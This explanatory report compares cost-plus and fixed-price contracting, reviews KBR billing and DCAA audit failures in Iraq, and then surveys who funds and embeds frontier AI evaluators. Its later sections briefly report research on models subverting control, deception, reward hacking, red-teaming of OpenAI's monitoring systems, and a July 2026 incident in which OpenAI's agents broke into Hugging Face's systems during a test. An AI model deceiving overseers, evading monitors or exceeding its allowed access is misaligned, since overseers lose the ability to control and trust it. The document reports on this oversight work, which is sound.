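A fixed price would have removed the incentive to overspend, but the Army could hardly have set a sensible one in June 2003. Miller found that the first version of the main troop-support order left out the dining halls at Camp Anaconda, which later had the largest dining contract in Iraq. The Army added the halls by letter in September. The Corps raised funding for the first fuel order from $24 million to $871 million over the order's life.

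In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) built a model of this problem inspired by the private construction industry. The buyer first decides how much to spend on design, knowing that a less detailed design leaves more to change once work has begun. Under a fixed price, the buyer must negotiate every change with a contractor who is already on site and hard to replace, whereas under cost-plus the buyer can order the change and pay for it. In the model, fixed prices suit simple jobs and cost-plus suits complex ones, where repeated renegotiation would cost more than a stronger incentive to cut costs would save.

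That cost can be large even in peacetime. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) used data from highway paving contracts to estimate what bidders expected to lose when plans changed, and put the cost of adapting at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. A passage from the same study, quoted in *Auctions versus negotiations*, says each dollar of change in the California contracts cost between 55 cents and about two dollars to renegotiate. The study did not compare paving under fixed prices with paving under cost-plus, so it measures only one side of the trade-off. Paving a road is far easier to plan than feeding an army, so changes in Iraq were probably more frequent.

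Bidders on fixed-price contracts can charge a premium for uncertainty, which the buyer pays even if the job goes smoothly. If a job will probably cost $100 million but has a one-in-four chance of costing $140 million, a bidder has to add at least $10 million to break even on average. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* found that contracts demanding high certainty about budget and delivery are disproportionately expensive for this reason, and that on complex projects the premium may more than cancel out the gains in efficiency.

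Another argument for cost-plus applies when the buyer does not know how cheaply the contractor could work. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a buyer who sees what a job cost but cannot tell whether the bill is high because the job was hard or because the contractor was lazy. In the version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, the cost equals the contractor's natural cost level minus its effort. The ideal contractor would keep looking for savings until the last dollar saved took a dollar's worth of effort. A contractor that keeps a share s of the savings stops when the last dollar saved takes s dollars' worth of effort, so under cost-plus, where s is zero, it makes no effort to save.

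Suppose that a contractor working efficiently would spend either $80 million or $100 million on a job, depending on its circumstances, and only the contractor knows which. A buyer who needs the job done has to offer a fixed price of at least $100 million, or a high-cost contractor will refuse. At that price, a low-cost contractor makes a $20 million profit. Under cost-plus, the low-cost contractor might waste $5 million through lack of effort, but the buyer would still pay only $85 million before the fee. Cost-plus is the better deal here because the waste is smaller than the profit the buyer would have paid under a fixed price. If the buyer knew that $80 million was enough, a fixed price would be better.

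Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the contractor choose from a menu of contracts. According to The Economist's *It's complicated*, firms with little room to cut costs would choose cost-plus, and more innovative firms would choose a fixed price, so the buyer learns something about a firm from its choice. A long menu would be impractical, but according to *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, Rogerson showed in 2003 that offering just one fixed-price and one cost-plus contract captures at least three-quarters of the ideal menu's benefit, provided that every cost level in the possible range is equally likely.

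ASBCA noted that under LOGCAP III the Army could issue each order at a fixed price or on a cost basis, so it could have started with cost-plus and switched to fixed prices once it knew what a camp needed. The theory also assumes that the buyer can see the true cost, which KBR's muddled fuel accounts did not show.

Some of the high prices in Iraq came from the buyer's priorities. According to one Corps memo, officials in Baghdad had told contractors to "do whatever was necessary, regardless of cost" to meet their schedules. The Army command that paid for LOGCAP had no spending limit on the program until the spring of 2004. A contractor with a fixed-price contract would also have charged heavily for such urgency.

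### Savings the buyer cannot see

A contractor can also save $5 million by doing a worse job. Suppose it replaces trained cooks with untrained ones, and the resulting illness costs the buyer $8 million. If the buyer cannot trace the illness to the kitchen, the contractor's calculation is the same as in the first example. Assuming the change again takes $1 million of unbilled effort, the contractor profits from it once s, its share of the savings, exceeds 0.2. At s = 0.5, the buyer saves $2.5 million on the bill but loses $8 million to illness. At s = 1, the buyer saves nothing and still loses the $8 million.

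*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses this danger using the example of private prisons. In its model, whoever runs the service can invest in improving it or in cutting its cost, and no contract can specify every aspect of quality. A private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee to do both, but it typically cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to any aspect of quality the contract does not cover. Although the model compares private firms with public employees, its result carries over to contract types because the problem comes from letting the provider keep what it saves.

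Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had made a more general version of the argument in 1991. If a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever isn't tested. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best with a flat wage. In procurement, the argument favours a low s when the buyer can measure the cost of the work but not its quality.

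Cost-plus removes the contractor's reason to skimp but gives it no reason to do good work, so the buyer still has to rely on inspection, the award fee or the contractor's wish to be hired again. Events in Iraq are at least consistent with the theory. GAO found that the troops and commanders who used LOGCAP were generally pleased with the service, and the Corps gave KBR better marks for quality than for business management. But people are easier to please when someone else is paying, and most of those customers did not pay the bill themselves.

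Soldiers in Iraq could tell whether a contractor had delivered their meals. The trade-off between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts is harsher when the buyer cannot easily judge the product even after delivery. For example, an evaluator paid a fixed price to test the safety of an AI model could save money by running fewer tests.

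## Why did the audits not stop the overpayments?

DCAA challenged KBR's fuel and dining bills within months. The officials who controlled payment released most of the disputed money anyway, because they disagreed with the auditors or thought they had no choice. In other cases, the auditing was poor. GAO later found that DCAA had approved contractors' accounting and billing systems after barely testing them.

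### Why officials overruled the auditors

DCAA could only advise on the fuel costs, and the Corps's contracting officer started from a presumption that favoured KBR. According to GAO, he believed that the government had to pay costs a contractor had already incurred unless the circumstances were unusual. He cited the fact that DCAA had never issued a Form 1, which would have blocked payment, as evidence that the circumstances were not unusual. DCAA officials told GAO that they disagreed with this interpretation. By his reasoning, auditors could question $84 million in a report and still seem to accept the costs because they had not blocked payment.

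He also had better arguments. Corps officials expected a court to side with KBR because the Corps had kept ordering the company to continue the work. New information also weakened the price comparison behind the largest finding. The Pentagon's fuel-buying agency had negotiated its prices assuming that each truck would make three trips to Iraq a month, but the trucks made only two, which raised the agency's real costs. DCAA's own director told Congress that the process had worked as intended and that the Corps had "rightly considered other evidence".

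DCAA withheld $236 million from contractors across eight of the audits that GAO examined. By September 2006, the contractors had received $148 million of this, $51 million was still in dispute, and the government had refused to pay $36 million, all of it from the dining settlement.

In another of these cases, DCAA withheld $12 million for electrical repairs because other subcontractors had quoted less for similar work. A Corps official released the money, citing the short deadline and the Corps's instruction to put schedules ahead of cost. DCAA officials complained that nobody had consulted them.

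By July 2006, officials had ruled on $1.4 billion of questioned costs across all contractors in Iraq and cut $386 million, or about 28 percent. DCAA had originally put the cuts at $453 million, but GAO found that the contractors had still received $67 million of that, which officials had only excluded from the fee calculation.

### Missing records and too few people

The presumption in favour of paying mattered so much because KBR had usually spent the money before negotiations began. Negotiations started late partly because of KBR's paperwork. The Corps could not agree on terms without an adequate proposal, and for six of the ten oil orders KBR did not submit one that DCAA could audit until the work was over. Before the oil contract, DCAA had judged KBR's system for estimating costs to be adequate, but it found the system inadequate once the war had multiplied the company's work.

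The troop-support contract, LOGCAP III, had similar problems. Charles Smith, the civilian who headed the Army office managing it until August 2004, told the Senate Democratic Policy Committee that KBR's accounting, estimating and subcontracting systems were so flawed that the company had to reconcile its accounts en masse (Smith, 2008, *Safeguarding Taxpayer Dollars in Iraq*).

The auditors were still struggling to get records two years later. At an April 2007 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Department of Defense's Management of Costs* (2007), the chairman, Carl Levin, read out a series of audit findings. In September 2005 DCAA complained that KBR had failed to produce some of its purchasing files. In November 2006 the auditors wrote that they "implore KBR management" to fix its systems. They also kept finding inflated estimates. DCAA compared two proposals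 with the same work under earlier orders and judged one in March 2006 to be $75 million too high and another in May to be almost $70 million too high.

Levin said that LOGCAP's managers had nevertheless given KBR high ratings and high fees. Smith made the same complaint and added that the Army had awarded high fees on about $1 billion of dining costs without evaluating the work. Senator John Warner asked the committee to remember that the war had grown unpredictably and that KBR's employees had worked in great danger. But Levin objected to the price of the work rather than its quality.

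The Army also had very few people managing the contract. Under the previous contract, LOGCAP II, Smith had a contracting officer, a contract specialist and a part-time lawyer to oversee about $100 million of work a year. He had the same number of staff for LOGCAP III, which grew to about $5 billion a year. Smith said DCAA and the agency that administered contracts in the field were also short of staff. The shortage began before the war, because the Pentagon had cut its contract-administration staff in the 1990s and then increased its spending on contracts from 2000.

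Smith may be partly responsible for the Army having so few contracting officers in the war zone itself. His commanding general wanted to station more there, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found that Smith had resisted the plan.

### The money the Army did not withhold

The Army could have given KBR a financial reason to finish its proposals sooner. A standard clause in LOGCAP III limited reimbursement to 85 percent of allowable costs until the two sides agreed on terms. KBR would have received the other 15 percent afterwards, so withholding it would mainly have deprived the company of the temporary use of the money.

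The Army overlooked the clause and paid KBR in full. The inspector general reported that officials discovered the mistake in February 2004. In March, the general in charge of the Army command that ran LOGCAP postponed enforcement for 30 days because the Army had been rewriting so many orders. Two more postponements delayed enforcement until August 15.

By then the Army's requirements had been stable for months, and the contracting officer under Smith decided to start withholding, which DCAA also recommended. On August 16 she gave KBR a draft letter announcing the decision, and KBR's representatives told her that it "would get turned around". She confirmed the decision to KBR the next morning. Later that day the command's new general, Jerome Johnson, called and told her to wait until KBR had estimated the effect on battlefield operations. An Army spokeswoman had already told reporters that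 the withholding would begin, and then had to tell them it was on hold for reasons she did not know.

KBR had warned that it would pass the shortfall on to its subcontractors, which could disrupt supplies to the troops. Two officials testified that a KBR representative had also threatened to sue them personally. KBR estimated the effect of the clause at $60 million a month, although some Army officials thought this was exaggerated. On a $5 billion-a-year contract, $60 million is close to 15 percent of the monthly bill.

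The generals had reason to worry, because the Army relied on one company, KBR, for most of its support in Iraq and had no contingency plan for losing it, although Pentagon rules required one. But the evidence that withholding payment would stop the work was weak. The Army never verified KBR's estimate, and both an internal Army memo of September 2004 and DCAA concluded that KBR could afford to carry on. Smith testified that whenever KBR warned about its cash flow, one of its senior managers later promised that it would never stop work.

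Halliburton had also guaranteed to supply whatever money KBR needed to perform the contract. The Army did not mention this guarantee when it asked for a formal exemption from the clause in October 2004. The Pentagon official who granted the exemption in February 2005 told the inspector general that she had not known about the guarantee.

The inspector general concluded that neither general had the authority to postpone the clause. The Army Materiel Command, their parent organisation, disagreed, arguing that no other contractor could have mobilised 19,000 workers at short notice. The inspector general replied that KBR's subcontractors did most of the work, so the Army could have considered dealing with them directly.

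### Why did Charles Smith lose his job?

Within about a day of Johnson's phone call, Smith learned he had lost his post when he arrived at a meeting with KBR and found a colleague in his place. In 2008 he told the New York Times that the Army had forced him out because he refused to approve more than $1 billion in charges for which KBR lacked credible records.

UPI's *Ex-Army official says fired over KBR audit* (2008) repeated the official's account, but the Army had not dismissed him. It moved him to planning the next LOGCAP contract and ended his temporary promotion a year later. The Star Tribune's *Postscript to KBR controversy* (2008) reported that Army officials denied removing him over the dispute but confirmed reversing his decision.

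The inspector general did not find enough evidence that Smith had lost his post because of the attempt to withhold money. A senior manager had told Smith in late June that he might be moved, and on July 30 Johnson had offered Smith's job to someone else. Witnesses gave two other reasons: progress on the backlog of orders without agreed terms was slow, and Smith had resisted sending more contracting officers to the war zone.

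The plan to replace Smith therefore came before the August confrontation. It could still have been connected to his wider dispute with KBR, because by his account the government had been preparing to withhold money since May.

The contracting officer who wrote the letter also left the program that autumn. In September her managers gave her 12 days' notice of a six-month deployment to the region, although the normal notice was 60 days and the command had never deployed anyone in her position. For personal reasons she could not go, and she eventually moved to another division and lost her temporary promotion. The inspector general concluded that this probably had more to do with other disagreements, including one over who should review KBR's costs, but called the handling of both moves unprofessional.

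### Hiring a contractor to check a contractor

Smith also said that the Army had replaced DCAA's audits with work by a private company, Resource Consultants, Inc. (RCI). *Army Overseer Tells of Ouster Over KBR Stir*, a New York Times story reposted by CorpWatch, called hiring an outside contractor to consider KBR's claims an "unusual step". The inspector general confirmed part of Smith's account in a preliminary review.

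In September 2004 the Army gave RCI two contracts, together worth $6 million, to analyse KBR's cost proposals. RCI worked for the Army teams that were negotiating the largest disputed costs. Under the contracts, RCI was supposed to add to DCAA's work. It had to take the audit reports into account, respond to them line by line, and explain its own estimates in a written final report.

In the dining dispute, RCI's estimates replaced the audits. In its record of the negotiation, the Army used those estimates as its only baseline and did not explain why they differed from DCAA's figures. By the inspector general's count, DCAA had questioned $360 million of the dining costs, so the $55 million settlement recovered about 15 percent of that amount. The contract file contained no final report from RCI, so the Army had no detailed written record of RCI's work.

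Smith believed that RCI had used regression, a statistical method, to estimate final costs from what KBR had already spent. That would fit the model the Army's cost team used to fill gaps in the headcounts. Smith objected that such an analysis needed reliable records, and that DCAA could have finished its audits with those records.

DCAA kept auditing KBR, and its later work on Camp Anaconda led to a trial. The evidence shows that RCI displaced DCAA in the dining settlement, but not that it did so across the whole contract. The inspector general was also concerned that RCI might have been performing an inherently governmental function, which US rules reserve for government employees because it is so closely tied to the public interest. A government price analyst would normally have done this work.

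The Army's hiring of RCI is the closest Iraq precedent for outsourcing oversight itself. The Army, not KBR, chose and paid RCI, so this was not a client-pays arrangement. But the Army had its own reason to want a quick agreement. A senior official had set a deadline of March 31, 2005, for negotiating all the outstanding LOGCAP III orders, and the Army settled the dining dispute that day.

RCI later became part of the outsourcing company Serco, which won a $117 million contract in February 2007 to help the Army manage the next version of LOGCAP. At the hearing that April, Senator John McCain said the government appeared to be delegating work it should do itself under the Army's new planning and support contract. Government Executive's *IG finds Army mismanaged contingency operations support contract* (2011) reports that the inspector general later found the Army had added millions of dollars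 of work to Serco's contract without competition and had disclosed bidders' confidential information without their consent.

### What GAO found inside DCAA

DCAA is a government agency, so a contractor could not replace it or cut its pay. GAO still found that some DCAA auditors had been too lenient with contractors.

GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) covers an investigation of complaints about three DCAA offices in California. At two of them, GAO examined 14 audits and found that the files did not support the published opinions. Supervisors had dropped findings and changed opinions without enough evidence. GAO also found that contractors and Pentagon contracting officials had improperly influenced several audits, including audits of price proposals at the third office. Some managers reprimanded, reassigned or threatened to discipline auditors who had talked to investigators.

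Diem Thi Le, a senior auditor with 19 years at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, told a Senate hearing in September 2008 that the agency had become "so metric-driven that our audit quality and independence have suffered", according to Government Executive's *Defense audit agency rapped by senators, whistleblowers* (2008). Auditors worked to budgeted hours and due dates rather than to the risks they saw. The pressure to close audits and meet a productivity rate often kept them from questioning costs.

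GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) describes a wider review of 69 assignments that seven DCAA offices around the country completed between 2004 and 2006. GAO found serious deficiencies in 65 of them and lesser ones in the other four.

Of the 69 assignments, 37 were audits of contractors' accounting, billing or estimating systems. Officials rely on these audits for years. A contractor with an approved billing system can send invoices straight to the payment office, and auditors test a contractor less once its systems have passed. In 33 of the 37 audits, DCAA had not tested enough to support its conclusions. Auditors had often checked only two, three or five transactions. GAO cited a federal audit manual that sets a minimum of 45 for this kind of test.

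An audit's chance of finding errors depends heavily on the size of its sample. Suppose one in twenty of a contractor's transactions is wrong. An auditor who picks five at random will find no errors 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). With 45 transactions, the chance of finding no errors falls to about 10 percent (0.95⁴⁵).

The other 32 assignments covered costs and payments. In 26 of them, the auditors checked for overpayments and billing errors but did not do enough testing to find such errors.

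One audit team spent 530 hours auditing a billing system that did not exist and reported that its controls were adequate. In another case, an auditor told GAO that he had skipped detailed tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it".

In a third case, auditors drafted a report listing eight significant deficiencies in the accounting system of an Iraq reconstruction contractor that GAO did not name. After the contractor objected, they dropped five and reduced the other three to suggestions, without doing any new work. Supervisors told staff to delete some documents and create others, and in one instance to copy a former supervisor's signature onto a new document. DCAA later promoted the supervisor who had approved the altered files to a job checking the quality of other audits.

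GAO blamed DCAA for valuing the number of audits over their quality. DCAA's own quality reviews had found similar problems but still rated the deficient audits satisfactory. By late 2009, according to GAO, DCAA had withdrawn 81 audit reports. Those reports had also affected hundreds of later audits, because auditors had used them to decide how much testing to do.

The figure of 65 out of 69 is not an estimate of DCAA's overall failure rate, because GAO did not choose the audits at random and focused on offices that gave contractors mostly favourable opinions. But the offices covered all five of DCAA's regions, so the problem was not limited to California.

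These failures do not explain the overpayments for fuel and meals, because DCAA had challenged those costs vigorously. In the Camp Anaconda dispute, pressure to finish an overdue report may instead have made auditors too harsh. Even auditors who take no money from a contractor may be under pressure from managers who judge them by how many reports they finish.

### Oversight since Iraq

DCAA changed its performance measures after the first GAO review, and the Pentagon set up a committee to oversee the agency. GAO welcomed these steps in 2009 but said the Pentagon had not fixed the underlying weaknesses in DCAA's mission, staffing and approach to auditing. GAO suggested that Congress give DCAA legal protections similar to those of inspectors general, and eventually consider making it independent of the Pentagon's finance chief or replacing it with an audit agency for the whole government.

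The Army reduced its dependence on KBR. Under LOGCAP IV, which it awarded in April 2007, KBR had to compete with DynCorp and Fluor for each order. This gave the Army other companies to turn to, which addressed the fear that had stopped the generals from withholding money.

Officials failed to check the bills even when contractors competed for the work. In 2018 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the Army had paid all 128 vouchers submitted under LOGCAP IV between 2015 and 2017, worth $2.4 billion, with little or no examination of the supporting documents. At least $536 million of that had questionable documentation that needed further analysis. The Inspector General's office faulted both the Army's contracting staff and DCAA.

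Contracting officers have also continued to disregard audit findings without giving proper reasons. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Department of Defense Contracting Officer Actions on Questioned Direct Costs* (2021) cites an earlier review that found eight DCAA audits where officers took no action on $304.8 million in questioned costs. In a separate evaluation of 30 audit reports on two of the largest defence contractors, the Inspector General found that officers had broken the rules in settling 14. In eight of these, they had not adequately explained or documented why they disagreed with $97 million in questioned costs. The officers may have been right about some of the money, but nobody can check this without knowing their reasons.

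DCAA also fell behind on its yearly audits of contractors' actual costs. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to hire private auditors to help clear the backlog. The DoD Office of Inspector General later examined 16 of the private auditors' audits, completed between October 2018 and September 2022. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence in eight of them, and the inspector general recommended that DCAA decide whether to revise or withdraw those reports, according to ExecutiveGov (2025).

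Half of the audits in the sample fell short, even though the government had hired these firms to check other companies' bills. The reviewers had deliberately picked audits that covered a lot of money and questioned little of it, so private auditors as a group may do better.

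## Who evaluates frontier AI systems today, and who pays them?

AI companies do most of the reported safety testing of their own frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Outside evaluators get their money from a mixture of donations, government funding and payments from the companies they assess. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is funding an assessment by a unit of the consulting firm Accenture. METR, a nonprofit with agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free. No evaluator's prices or contract type appear to be public.

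### Who does the testing

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies the organisation behind every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards and traces that organisation's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal. The other 166 or so came from outside organisations, roughly two per card. The same organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

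The researchers also found that the funding was more concentrated, by a statistically significant margin, than it would be if funders and evaluators had been matched at random. A small set of charitable, corporate and government funders appeared repeatedly. Several evaluators could therefore lose income at once if a single funder changed its priorities, though this doesn't prove that any funder influences results.

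The map includes only links that an evaluator or a funder has disclosed, so company support may be more common than it shows. If a company gave an evaluator $500,000 worth of free model use and neither disclosed it, the evaluator would look independent of that company. The count also gives a short quiz the same weight as a two-month investigation, so companies' share of the work could be well above or below 68 percent.

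System cards are also a poor guide to evaluations of a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The newest arrangements also look at whole companies, and they rely on embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have.

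### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

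- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including any attempt to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In Iraq, the US government could refuse to pay KBR after a bad audit. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and no outside official has to act on them.

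The accord also does not establish who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm to judge safety controls that the firm had helped design, or limit the audit to a few minor risks and publish the favourable result. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

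The signatories added deadlines in commitments the White House published on December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

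A company could meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that had not yet examined anything. It could also hire the auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Because each company hires its own auditor, meeting the deadline would probably mean using the client-pays model.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that anyone can yet do an audit in the usual sense. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish new evidence. A financial auditor can compare an invoice with a timesheet, but AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

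### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in an essay on September 12. Six days later, Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they are aligned, which broadly means that they behave as their developers intend.

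Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They could also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, or at least $200 million a year each if spread evenly. These are investment forecasts, not contract prices, so they don't show what Accenture will charge, but they are very large for this field. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, meant to cover everything from capability research to incident investigations.

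METR began working inside Anthropic in October. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the company's own assessments of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

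Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help people misuse its models and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and report what they conclude.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's proposal by promising outside researchers "employee level" access too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

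Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look for signs of this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models. It will also examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

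METR plans to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In October it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has provisionally agreed to test those systems again.

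The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge independently whether the training process is safe, because it would be helping to fix that process.

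The pilots fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the task. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI ran the pilots voluntarily.

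Restricted access matters because an outsider who sees only the finished model can miss a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits when companies let in more embedded evaluators, but METR has made the same argument about final-checkpoint testing.

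| Evaluator and company | Type of body | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty unit at Anthropic | Commercial consultancy | Anthropic; Accenture also plans to invest | Comparable to an employee's | No settled standard for reporting |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | METR's donors; AI companies provide free model use | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
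| Apollo Research at OpenAI | AI safety research organisation | Unclear | Selected models, data and records for four months | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Commercial AI company | Unclear | Model internals and training runs | Goodfire publishes some findings; OpenAI is the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit | METR's donors; AI companies provide free model use | Checkpoints and records from one training run | METR, within the pilot's disclosure rules |
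| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Unclear | OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks | Transluce, within the pilot's disclosure rules |

### Money, free access and other business

METR has the clearest public position on funding. It relies on donations, plus a small amount of income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

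METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR's work would become more expensive. If it withdrew access to its internal systems, some projects could end altogether. METR's donors protect it from losing a fee, but they cannot replace that access.

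In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, free or subsidised model use, or both. Some assessors decline it. The policy predates the pilots by a year, so it does not establish whether Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce is taking money for the current work.

OpenAI says it pays evaluators because qualified organisations need stable funding to survive and keep up with new models. It promises that payment never depends on the result of an assessment. That rules out a bonus for favourable results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired for the next model still has a reason to keep its client happy. Evidence from other industries bears on whether this incentive leads assessors to write more favourable reports.

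Anthropic defends its arrangement with Accenture partly by arguing that nothing better exists yet. In September it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report. It also insisted that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so it would probably survive losing Anthropic's fees. But the two companies do a lot of other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group the previous December, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre at Accenture that designs new services using Claude.

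Accenture now advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" to its customers, along with Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, it would be reporting bad news about a product its parent company sells. This is an organizational conflict of interest, the defence contracting term for a situation in which a contractor's other business could bias its judgement. Accenture also has a reason to want the truth, since its customers would blame it for installing an unsafe system. That reason is stronger for faults customers would notice, such as leaked data, than for dangers that fall mainly on the public.

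Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator is still in an awkward position when its client might buy it.

KBR's fee on LOGCAP III is public, but no comparable figure seems to be available for any AI evaluator. Without knowing an evaluator's contract type, outsiders can't tell whether it would earn more by running more tests or fewer.

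OpenAI's standard terms help explain the lack of public information about what evaluators charge. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator that signed such a contract could not reveal its price without permission. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality, but not how OpenAI calculates the payment.

### Who decides what the public can read

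Under those 2025 terms, evaluators had to submit their work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract, OpenAI's confidential information also included whatever an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model. Several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, did publish reports under these terms, but OpenAI could have stopped them.

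Anthropic's older terms were similar. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the METR reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The reviewers worked from a single internal document, so they saw relatively little that Anthropic might want to hide.

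The terms for the embedded METR team are better. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact, but Amodei's essay limited redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, and ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

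The first results came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

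Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. The publication of this disagreement suggests that Anthropic was not determined to suppress bad news.

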